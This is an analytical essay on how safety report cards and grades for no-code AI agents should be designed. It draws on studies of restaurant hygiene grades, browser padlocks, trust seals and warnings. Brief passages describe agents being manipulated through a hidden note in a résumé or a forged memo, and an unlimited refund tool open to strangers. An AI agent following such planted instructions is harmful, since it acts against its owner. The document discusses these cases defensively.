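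Grades also go out of date. New York inspects A restaurants once a year, B restaurants twice a year and C restaurants every four months, which makes sense for kitchens that deteriorate slowly. But one new connection can make an agent's grade obsolete, so the platform should withdraw the grade whenever the builder changes who can use the agent, what it can read, what it can do or whose account it uses, rather than wait for a scheduled review. A new greeting doesn't require withdrawing the grade. Changes to the written instructions are harder to classify, since one added sentence can remove a safeguard, and a fresh scan is probably easier than guessing which sentences matter.

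### The Los Angeles hospital study

A grade based on a sensible formula may still not make anything safer. Restaurant grading has the longest record on whether grades improve safety, and one study did more than any other to make it popular.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Jin and Leslie used this sudden change to measure what grades do in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They combined the county's inspection results with tax records of restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions across California.

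Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% after letter grades were introduced. Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene scores before, was now about 5% higher for a restaurant with an A than for one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The fall in admissions was the most important evidence, because scores might have risen simply because inspectors became more lenient once a letter was at stake. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the fall, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner.

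The hospital estimate rests on two comparisons. The first sets the change in Los Angeles against the change in the rest of California. The second repeats this for digestive illnesses that food does not cause, in case admissions in Los Angeles were changing for some other reason. In simplified form,

effect = (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere, foodborne illness) − (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere, other digestive illness).

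This comparison works only if foodborne illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same course as in the rest of the state. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that it probably would not have. They reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added decades of illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

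The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly in Southern California and apparently caused by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and were falling well before the first grade card went up. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, had almost the same salmonella rate as Los Angeles in 1997, at about 20 cases per 100,000 people. By 1999 the rate had fallen by 41% in Los Angeles and 46% in Orange County.

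Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none had. The imaginary grades appeared to reduce admissions by 24% to 27%, the same range as the real grades in Los Angeles. When they corrected a further problem in the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the fall in Los Angeles remained pronounced compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which is possible, for example if restaurant chains cleaned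 up all their kitchens in the region. But the eggs are a better explanation, because the spillover would have to be about as large in Orange County as the direct effect was in Los Angeles, and the decline began years before the rules.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the hospital result, it is again unclear whether higher scores came from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. By 2019, nearly 30 other jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades, and people had cited the hospital figure in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Proposals for agent report cards that cite a one-fifth drop in food poisoning rely on a figure that has not held up.

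### Grade inflation and noise

Grades can also become uninformative. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and studied San Diego and New York most closely. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the letter did little to help diners tell restaurants apart. New York's grades varied more, but a good score did not meaningfully predict cleanliness at later inspections. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010, and found that the system shifted inspectors' time from more hazardous restaurants to resolving grade disputes.

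Later studies of New York are more favourable. Researchers at the city's health department examined more than 43,400 restaurants inspected between 2007 and 2013 and found that the probability of an A-range score rose by 35% (summarised in Krisberg, 2015). The department was evaluating its own programme, but Meltzer and colleagues, who were mostly at universities in the city, also found that final inspection scores improved, by about 17% of the earlier average. These results are compatible with Ho's, because the average kitchen may have improved while a single inspection remained a poor guide to any one kitchen.

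New York's diners seem to respond to the letters. Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, followed more than 15,000 restaurants for 28 months and accounted for differences in their underlying compliance. Compared with a B, an A raised revenue and made closure less likely, and a C did the opposite. Meltzer and colleagues found no clear gain in revenue for restaurants as a whole. Together, the studies suggest that diners switched restaurants rather than eating out more.

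An agent-building platform risks both failures. Noise is easier to measure, because the platform can scan the same agent ten times and count how often the letter changes. The letter may well change if a language model does some of the checking, and a builder who gets a B on Monday and a D on Tuesday without editing the agent will reasonably stop believing either grade.

Grade inflation is more tempting, because the platform sets the cut-offs and usually wants builders to publish their agents. Builders will also complain about a D but not about an undeserved A. Publishing the distribution of grades would make inflation visible, and it might help readers too. *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* (Kim and Martin, 2021) found that people misjudged how restaurants ranked against one another and that showing them the distribution partly corrected this. A platform could also have experts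 examine a random sample of its A agents every few months and report how many had a serious flaw. A rate of one in five would mean that the criteria for an A need to change.

### Grading everyone or flagging the worst

A platform could avoid inflated top grades by not awarding top grades at all. The review site Yelp has tried something close to this in two stages, which can be roughly compared.

In 2013 Yelp began showing San Francisco restaurants' official hygiene scores, out of 100, on their pages. In October 2015 it added a prominent alert to the pages of 151 restaurants that had scored 70 or below, which the city classes as "poor". In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) measured signs that users intended to buy, such as calling a restaurant or looking up directions. Posting the scores reduced these by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. The alert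 reduced them by a further 9%, although the scores had already been posted for more than two years.

Visitors seem to have responded to the alert itself. In Dai and Luca's *Online Appendix for Digitizing Disclosure*, restaurants that scored just below the alert cutoff lost visitor interest compared with those just above it. Restaurants that scored 71 to 75, just high enough to avoid an alert, showed no measurable loss compared with higher-scoring ones.

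The flagged restaurants also improved after the alerts began. The chance that a restaurant with a poor score would get another at its next inspection fell by 11 percentage points more than for other restaurants, or by 23 points in a narrower sample. Michael Luca had expected such improvement to matter most. When the alerts were announced, he told HeraldNet that a big effect on foodborne illness would be very hard to achieve unless restaurants changed their behaviour.

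An alert is attractive for an agent's report card because it emphasizes the few findings that need action and avoids presenting a high score as an achievement. Under San Francisco's definitions, for example, a restaurant with a score above 90 counts as "good" but may still have high-risk violations. Even a deserved high score can mislead. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure* that high hygiene scores on Yelp reduced demand, apparently because people thought the scores described how healthy or tasty the food was.

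The Yelp study does not settle the choice, however. The alert was shown in addition to the scores, so its effect alone is unknown. Diners also responded to a warning by choosing another restaurant, but the shop owner has no other agent to switch to.

The threshold for an alert should also be different, based on what an agent can do, however many other agents can do the same. Yelp's San Francisco alerts covered roughly the worst 5% of restaurants, and a later version for Chicago and Los Angeles covered only the lowest 1%, according to The Columbian's *Yelp launches new hygiene alerts to flag restaurants in Chicago and LA*. A quota keeps alerts rare, which suits a review site. It would be a mistake on a platform where a fifth of agents let strangers move money, because most of those agents' builders would get no alert.

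On this evidence, a severe finding deserves its own alert whether or not the card has a letter grade. The case for adding a letter is weaker. A letter gives builders of middling agents a reason to improve, which an alert for severe findings does not, but people may misread an A. A platform that wants both an alert and a grade could use two or three plain categories, such as "fix before publishing", "improvements available" and "no problems found in these checks", and leave out the top mark.

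### Letter grades for AI models

Letter grades for AI already exist, but mostly for models rather than the agents people build with them. The best documented system is RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a report card for more than 40 models. Each model is tested with over 1,000 prompts for reliability and over 200 that simulate attacks. The results determine ratings for six "pillars", which a formula combines into a score out of 100 and a letter from A to F.

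Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports that, as of September 2025, scores ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of models had an A or B. These grades were far better spread than San Diego's. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, suggested that teams could require a minimum total score, such as 75, before using a model.

The original weights show why a minimum total is not enough. They were 25% for security, 20% each for reliability and privacy, 15% each for transparency and safety, and 5% for reputation. An imaginary model that scores 40 on security and 90 on every other pillar would total 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 90 = 77.5, which clears the threshold. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, recommends that security teams also check whether a model meets a minimum on individual pillars, which has much the same effect as a ceiling. A professional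 team can be expected to check the pillar scores, but a shop owner may read only the letter grade.

In June 2026 the alliance announced a new version that also covers agents. It replaces the reputation pillar with "Excessive Agency", which examines whether a system stays within its scope and boundaries (Catteddu, 2026, *RiskRubric Updates*). The bicycle shop's agent would do worst on this pillar, which has a weight of 16% before adjustments for the type of system. Without those adjustments, an agent with zero on Excessive Agency and full marks on every other pillar would score 84.

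Two other changes would be worth copying. First, any organisation that runs a RiskRubric scanner must show that its scores stay reasonably stable when it retests the same system, and must disclose when it is grading its own product. Second, a confidence index rises with the number of separate scanners that contributed to a score. The index is useful, but it does not show whether any of those scanners inspected the refund tool.

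None of these grades would have helped the shop owner much. The owner's agent could run on the highest-rated model and still pay refunds to strangers, because the flaw is in its settings. Showing the model's grade beside the agent's name could do harm if the owner mistook it for a grade of the agent.

There is less research on how people read such labels. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about prototype labels for AI models, styled after the European Union's energy labels and the Nutri-Score labels on food. The labels showed a model's accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness, with colours and an overall rating. Most interviewees liked them. One said it was like shopping for a washing machine, and several liked that they could compare models without reading a paper.

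The interviewees were much less sure what the ratings meant. The researchers counted 20 remarks that showed confusion about how the overall score was produced and 14 about the colours. "What does it mean for me when it is green?" one interviewee asked. Another thought "robustness" meant that the model seldom makes things up, when it actually meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Eleven of the 16 had at least trained a basic model and only one called himself a beginner, so no-code builders would probably be more confused. The study recorded opinions, not decisions, so it cannot show whether a label would lead anyone to choose a better model.

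Several interviewees liked the idea of adjusting the label's weights to suit their own priorities. That is reasonable for a trade-off between speed and energy use, but with a safety grade, the owner of the bicycle shop could raise an F to a B by giving refunds less weight.

### The builder as diner and restaurant

A restaurant hygiene grade can steer diners away from dirty restaurants, or it can push restaurants to clean up because they expect diners to react. The second effect appeared almost at once in Louisville, Kentucky. *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality* (2017) reports that after the city announced a partnership with Yelp to publish hygiene scores, restaurants lost 14% to 16% fewer points at their first inspections.

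A shop owner who builds an agent both reads its grade and has to fix its flaws. The person who learns of a flaw can therefore fix it, but there is no pressure from customers seeing the grade, which seems to have led restaurants to improve. Los Angeles had inspected restaurants for years before 1998, with average scores steady at around 75%. The average rose to about 90% after restaurants posted letter grades in their windows. New York's restaurants also faced inspections and fines long before the city introduced letter grades in 2010, and anyone could look up their scores online. In both cities, the change was that customers could see a letter grade from the street.

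A grade that only the builder sees resembles restaurant inspections before letter grades were introduced, though a restaurateur can notice a dirty kitchen, while the shop owner may not know that strangers can use the refund tool. The findings alone could therefore help that owner a great deal. But the restaurant studies give no reason to think that adding a letter grade to a private list of findings would make it much more useful.

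Showing the grade to other people would restore some pressure, but also the incentive to dispute findings and to switch off a risky tool during a scan. Unlike a restaurant's failing grade, an agent's public F would help attackers, who could use it to find an easy target and use a public list of findings to rob it. It would be better to show the grade to someone who has a stake in the agent and no wish to attack it, such as an employer's administrator. For a shop with no administrator except its owner, the payment company might fill this role, since it already has reason to care who can issue refunds.

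## How people read a clean result

A green "Protected" label on the bicycle shop's agent could give its owner what people usually call a "false sense of security". The phrase covers three different things that could happen to the owner:

- **Misreading.** The owner thinks the scan covered something it did not, such as a limit on refunds.
- **Extra trust.** The owner feels more confident in the agent.
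- **Reduced care.** The owner skips a precaution, such as e-mailing the agent a forged memo to see what it does.

Misreading a clean result, trusting the agent more and taking less care can each happen without the others. An owner who misreads the label but ignores it comes to no harm, and one who reads it correctly may reasonably trust the agent a little more. Reduced care lets flaws survive, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. There is good evidence of misreading, fair evidence of extra trust and very little evidence of reduced care.

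### The browser padlock

From the 1990s, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that outsiders cannot read or alter what passes between browser and site. The padlock doesn't identify who runs the site, and a fraudster can encrypt a fake bank's website as easily as a real bank can encrypt its own.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States for *It builds trust with the customers* (2022). Only 11% thought the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. So 89% had a misconception, though some of their mistakes were mild. For example, some people who ticked the wrong answer "the website is secure" may have been thinking of the connection. The 51% who thought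 the padlock meant it was safe to enter data made a more dangerous mistake.

Earlier in the survey, the respondents had looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and explained how they judged its trustworthiness. Some saw a padlock, some a neutral settings icon and some no icon. Of those who saw the padlock, 44% mentioned it, while 23% to 26% of the others mentioned its absence. Most people went by the shop's appearance and content, so many of those who misunderstood the padlock were not relying on it.

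The people who did mention it gave very different answers about whether they would go ahead with their order:

| Would probably continue with the order | Padlock shown | No icon |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 89% | 17% |
| Did not mention it | 63% | 61% |
| Everyone | 74% | 50% |

The padlock made almost no difference for people who did not mention it. The top row calls for caution because people who notice a padlock may differ from people who notice that one is missing. The bottom row is more reliable, since the pictures were assigned at random. Among respondents who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The purchase was imaginary, and the researchers suspect that people think about the padlock less when they aren't answering survey questions about security.

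In 2023, Chrome replaced its padlock icon with a neutral settings icon. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that the padlock no longer distinguished one site from another. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, but ten years later more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a padlock too. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted connections as insecure.

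A green grade on an agent has the padlock's two weaknesses, because it means little once most agents have one and builders will probably think it covers more than the scan does. Copying Chrome and showing nothing when a scan finds nothing could mislead builders as badly. A browser can establish with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, so the lack of a warning is reliable on that point, but a scan that misses a large share of flawed agents can't make it reliable. People also make little use of the absence of a warning, which only 6% of the survey's respondents mentioned. It would be better to report the clean result in a neutral colour, state its limits and keep strong colours for findings.

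### Website trust seals

A trust seal is a badge that a certifying company lets a website display. It resembles an agent's badge more closely than the padlock does, because the company is vouching for how the site behaves or how secure it is.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined which sites obtain these seals. He checked members of TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, against results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for junk mail, spyware and other nuisances. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained after he accounted for a site's popularity and type.

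Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites were disproportionately likely to seek the seal, and TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, granted it to them. A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, although the sample is too small to prove that the seal indicated trustworthiness. BBBOnLine's process was also slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

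TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. The comparison is also open to a fair objection, because TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal information, and a site could meet its rules while sending customers hundreds of e-mails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users take the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If he is right, the seal could be accurate about privacy and still mislead most of the people who saw it.

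Edelman also shows that a certificate should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones do. An agent platform that scans everything avoids part of the problem he describes, because builders don't apply for the result. The problem returns if the badge is optional and builders can show it to customers, since those with the most to hide may want it most.

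Other seals are based on a security scan, much like an agent's badge. The provider scans a client's website every day or week and supplies an image for the site to display. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues built a web shop with twelve known flaws and had eight providers scan it. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws its service covered, and two providers found none.

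The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. The team allowed one working day for each site and found severe flaws in seven. On three of the four web shops in the group, they could order goods at prices they chose. As with the bicycle shop's refund flaw, a scanner can't detect this without information about what a price is for. Nine volunteers are a poor sample, but the team also matched 2,238 sites that had seals with similar sites that did not, and found no sign that the sites with seals took better precautions overall.

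These studies show that the seals deserved little trust, but not how much people trusted them. Most seal providers advertised increases in sales, typically of 5% to 20%, but their evidence was testimonials from their own customers.

When a site failed its scan and did not fix the problem in time, most seal providers just made the image invisible, so shoppers could not tell a failed site from one that had never had a seal. Attackers could tell by checking the page's code every day. Over two months, the team saw seals vanish or reappear on 333 sites. A report card could easily repeat this fault, so an agent that loses its green badge should get a mark in its place that its builder can see but strangers cannot.

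### Security labels for connected devices

Home cameras, thermostats and other connected devices have a record of weak security, and several governments have considered labelling them. Two experiments compare a graded label with a single seal of approval.

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 2,918 British adults to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, features and whether they carried a label. Each person saw only one kind of label: a grade on a coloured A-to-G scale like the one on fridges, a seal, or a short list of details. The list gave the date when security updates would end and stated whether the device shared personal data with other companies. Afterwards, participants estimated how likely it was that somebody could hack a device with that label.

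| Label | Odds of choosing the device, compared with no label | Estimated chance of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.6 times | 43% |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 times | 44% |
| Grade D | 2.2 times | 58% |
| Grade G | 0.8 times | 63% |
| Details, favourable | 5.2 times | 51% |
| Details, unfavourable | 2.1 times | 55% |

People read the A and the seal almost the same way, so a platform that swapped its A for a green tick would probably change very little. More surprisingly, even a grade of D doubled the odds that people would choose a device, as did a list stating that updates would end soon and that the device shared personal data. Participants apparently gave devices credit for having a label at all.

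Johnson and colleagues conclude that the labels did not create a false sense of security, because people still expected a 43% chance of hacking when a device had a grade of A. This shows that people didn't take an A as a guarantee, but it doesn't show whether 43% was too low, too high or about right. The devices were imaginary, so they had no true rate of hacking to compare with the estimates, and nobody estimated the risk for a device without a label.

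In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 500 American adults to pick the most secure of four products. With a single seal, participants chose correctly 21% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 46% of the time with shields ranked from bronze to diamond, 52% with a dense table of facts modelled on nutrition labels, and 88% with a row of one to five locks, which the researchers had designed themselves. A seal can't help with this task because it looks the same on every product that qualifies, and the shields help only people who know that diamond outranks platinum.

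Participants in the study often assumed that products had protections the label did not mention, and they tended to do so more when the label gave more information. This matters more here than the locks' success, because a no-code builder rarely has to choose between four agents. Two of the labels also had a QR code leading to further details. Each participant had 24 opportunities to scan one, about 12,000 in all, but the details pages received only 42 visits. Scanning a code takes more effort than clicking a link, but a designer who puts a safety scan's limitations on a second page should still expect few builders to read them.

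### Whether people take less care

A direct test of whether a clean result makes people less careful would show them one and count what they check afterwards. None of the studies above did this. The nearest measurements of real behaviour concern passwords, and their results differ. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues summarise two of them. In a 2019 experiment by Ma and colleagues, more people clicked on phishing links or typed passwords into phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. In 2007, Schechter and colleagues removed the padlock and the HTTPS prefix during simulated online banking, and every participant still typed in a password.

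Both results could be right. A positive mark may encourage a few hesitant people, while its absence stops hardly anyone. Motivation probably matters too. Kirlappos and Sasse (2012), in *Security Education against Phishing*, observe that shoppers tempted by a bargain look for signs that a site is trustworthy and pay little attention to warnings. The bicycle shop's owner has spent a day on the agent and wants to publish it, and may likewise be hoping to see a green shield that a casual visitor would overlook.

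Accounts from people who build software with AI suggest that many check very little. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 132 descriptions of how people checked AI-written code, taken from blogs, forums and news articles. People skipped testing and review in 36% of the descriptions, trusted the code without verifying it in 18%, and left the checking to the AI in 10%. They tested or edited the code themselves in 29%.

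These percentages can't be generalized to all vibe coders, because one article could supply several accounts, and because the researchers selected sources that showed signs of vibe coding, such as minimal testing, and excluded experienced developers who reviewed everything. The accounts are more useful for showing where the confidence comes from. The application works right away, and its maker takes that as proof that it is sound. The shop owner could gain the same confidence from an afternoon of successful test messages, before any scan has run.

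Fawzy and colleagues review older studies that are consistent with this. In one, beginners in a class felt more confident with AI coding tools but often did not understand the concepts behind the code. In another, people with no programming training struggled to check whether generated code was correct. Both studies predate the coding agents of 2026, which can do far more without help and so give a beginner even less to inspect.

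However, how much people say they trust a tool is a poor guide to how carefully they check its work. Fawzy and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools or planned to, although about 46% distrusted the output. In the 2026 survey of coding agents described earlier, developers who knew of security incidents were, if anything, less careful when approving an agent's actions. A card that makes builders more sceptical will therefore not necessarily make them check more.

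### Microsoft's shields

Microsoft wants its protection labels to reassure makers. Its release plan describes the feature's business value as "a sense of security and trust" in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft has also promoted the label as a way to increase makers' sense of security. Trust in Copilot Studio is a commercial goal, but the shop owner needs to know what this particular agent could do wrong.

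The "Protected" label makes all three problems more likely. The word describes an outcome, although the label is based mainly on sign-in and company policy, and the green shield encourages confidence. According to Microsoft's documentation, "Protected" means that no immediate action is required, "based on detected signals". An owner who forgets that qualifier has a reason to stop checking.

Clicking the label opens a summary that includes how many messages Microsoft has blocked. The sample screen in the documentation shows 496 blocked messages in a week, about 80% of them as potential threats. A builder could take such a number as proof that the protection works or as a sign that the agent is under attack. The number does not measure how many attacks got through. In a separate article on real-time protection, Microsoft concedes that the built-in defences may not be enough for organisations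 with advanced security needs.

Reassurance can still be useful. Someone whose agent only recites a shop's opening hours should not spend a weekend trying to break it, and an accurate clean result saves that person the effort. Even when a clean result makes builders less careful than they should be, people are not always worse off. On the invented platform described earlier, 200 of 1,000 agents have a serious flaw. Suppose builders would find and fix 30% of these flaws on their own, and fix everything the scan reports. The table shows how many flawed agents remain.

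| | Builders keep checking after a clean result | Builders stop checking after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 140 | (no result to rely on) |
| Scan catches 60% | 56 | 80 |
| Scan catches 20% | 112 | 160 |

Without a scan, builders end up with 140 flawed agents. If they have a scan and stop checking for themselves, they end up with 80 using the better scan and 160 using the weaker one. When everyone stops checking, a scan does harm if it catches a smaller share of flaws than the builders would have caught themselves.

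That comparison has to be made separately for each type of flaw. Copilot Studio's scan reliably detects missing sign-in, so the shop owner can stop worrying about it after a clean result. The scan, as documented, does not check for a refund limit, but the owner could discover that the limit is missing in five minutes by asking the agent for a large refund in a test. The owner sees one green shield for both flaws and can't tell from it which one the scan has ruled out.

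### Making a clean result more accurate

Three remedies are easy to implement: naming what the scan did not check, dating the result, and replacing an A with "no problems found in these checks". The evidence for them is indirect because the experiments tested shoppers, not people building agents.

Naming what was not checked makes sense because people otherwise assume protections that nobody mentioned. But accurate detail can also reassure people who should stay cautious. After respondents in the padlock survey saw Chrome's information panel, which confirmed that the connection was secure, the share willing to buy rose from 21% to 78% among those who had noticed that a settings icon had replaced the padlock. The panel contained no evidence that the shop was honest. A list of seventeen passed checks could reassure a builder in the same way, so the gap should appear before the list, on the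 same screen. It should also be specific to the agent. A shop owner can act on "We did not check whether refunds have a limit", but "no scan can find everything" is true of every agent and easy to ignore.

A date is useful if people can see it. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, a list of details with a late end date for updates and no data sharing was far more attractive than one with an early date and data sharing. The two features changed together, so the date may not explain the whole difference, but people clearly responded to facts printed on the label. Some seal providers instead left the seal on a site that had stopped passing and revealed the lapse only on a separate status page. An edit can make an agent's result obsolete, so "Checked on 3 March, before you connected the payment service" would be more informative than the date alone.

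Replacing the A removes the suggestion of excellence and limits the claim to the checks that ran, but it may not be enough. Lovable already uses similar wording and has to explain in its documentation what "No issues found" leaves out. A less reassuring mark may still make people more inclined to look at the details. Chromium Blog reports that in a live Chrome experiment, people opened the site controls more often when a neutral icon replaced the padlock. The survey found the reverse, with 40% clicking the neutral icon and 50% the padlock. I give more weight to the live experiment because it recorded what people did in their own browsers, although the post gives no figures.

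Each of these remedies can make people too cautious. The shop in the padlock survey was legitimate, but removing the icon still cut the share of willing buyers from 74% to 50%. A builder who gets too little reassurance may waste days on a harmless agent or switch off a feature that customers need.

A platform could settle much of this with an experiment. It would ask builders to finish a practice agent containing a flaw that the scan cannot detect, such as an unlimited refund tool. It would randomly assign each builder to see a green A, the words "no problems found in these checks", the same words with the refund gap named, or no card at all. The platform would then count how many builders open the refund settings or request a test refund before they publish. The group without a card is essential because builders who check nothing after a green A might not have checked anyway. To have an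 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the share who check, at the usual 5% significance level, the platform would need about 350 builders in each group. Afterwards, it would ask all the builders what the scan had covered and how far they trusted the agent. Their answers would show whether those who skipped the check had misread the card, trusted it too much or simply wanted to finish.

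## Wording and placing a warning so that it is understood

When a scan finds a flaw, the report card has to stop someone who would rather continue. Many security specialists used to think warnings could not do this, because people in laboratory studies had dismissed most of the browser warnings they saw.

### Warnings in real browsers

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that view on over 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to users who had agreed to share statistics. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss to continue.

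| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The connection may not be private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at every warning except Chrome's connection warning, which appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. So warnings can stop people in the middle of something else, like the shop owner pressing Publish.

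Part of the gap between the two connection warnings comes from how the browsers worked. Chrome didn't let people continue to certain important sites, such as PayPal, if the connection looked wrong. Its click-through rate therefore left out sites where people might have been most careful, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox remembered when someone had accepted a faulty site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turns back once from one faulty site and continues to a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

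Warnings also need to be accurate. Google's list of malware and phishing sites was almost never wrong, but many connection warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. Earlier research had found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites. People who dismiss connection warnings may therefore be making a sensible choice, and designers should expect people to dismiss a card that warns about harmless settings.

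Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of connection warnings, and nearly half of those who continued past a warning had decided within 1.5 seconds. Anything the shop owner needs to know should therefore be in the first line or two.

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's connection warning to separate the effect of design from other causes of the gap in click-through rates between the two browsers. Chrome's rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation window. Allowing for that, they estimate that design explains between a third and half of the gap.

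Adding a picture of a policeman or a red traffic light to Chrome's warning did not help, and a picture of a staring criminal lowered the share of people who continued past it by only 1.4 percentage points. Requiring a second click to continue deterred very few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

### Warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared warnings that interrupt people with one that does not. Sixty people came to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of online shopping. They bought small items with their own accounts, then received fake Amazon and eBay e-mails. Those who followed the links saw their browser's phishing warning, except for a control group.

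| Warning | People in group | Entered personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning was a small box that offered no choices. It could take five seconds to appear, and it vanished if the person was typing. Six of the ten people given this warning missed it at least once, and the group did no better than people who saw no warning.

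Internet Explorer's interrupting warning did worse than Firefox's partly because it resembled a routine message that people had learned to ignore. One participant thought the danger "couldn't be that bad" because the browser still let them continue. The groups were small, and people used the browser they already had, so the difference may partly reflect who used each browser.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with agents. The researchers gave 303 people tasks to complete with an agent that had been secretly manipulated by the research team, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé. With a static notice at the start, 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, compared with 20% with a reminder that stayed on screen and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

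Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check what the agent had done. Detection rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert in a task about cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an e-mail task. The figures for single tasks are rough because the groups that saw the reminder and the alert had 60 people each. Still, they suggest that the shop owner would do better with "ask your agent for a £500 refund and see what it does" than with "review your agent's e-mail activity".

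People who saw a reminder or an alert but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the presence of warnings as evidence that the system was well protected. A builder who sees the card flag one problem might likewise assume it would have flagged any others.

A small coloured label may make people more aware of possible harms without changing their behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser add-on that labels each chatbot reply and explains possible problems if the user clicks on the label. It is designed never to interrupt. After a week with visible labels, nearly all of the 45 participants said they were more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. The study had no separate control group, and the add-on flagged 44% of replies, which is a lot of warnings to act on.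 It is similarly easy to notice a severity badge on an agent's overview page and not act on it.

### Chrome's redesign

In 2014 Google replaced Chrome's connection warning. The old title was "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", followed by a paragraph about operating systems and security credentials. The new title was "Your connection is not private", and one sentence below it warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The reading level fell from about US eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

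The new warning also used what *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) calls opinionated design, which is visual design that makes the safe choice prominent and easy. A bright blue button took people back to safety. To continue, they had to click a plain "Advanced" link and then a second link it revealed.

The team tested combinations of wording and design on early versions of Chrome, with over 4,000 warnings for each combination. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people took the safe course.

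| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Google released the grey version to everyone. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the release, and it was still 61% several months later. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings.

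The new wording alone added only 1.2 percentage points, so rewriting a warning may achieve very little if the two buttons beneath it remain equally prominent. The experiment did not include the old wording in the new design, so it is unclear whether plain wording helps once the safe choice stands out.

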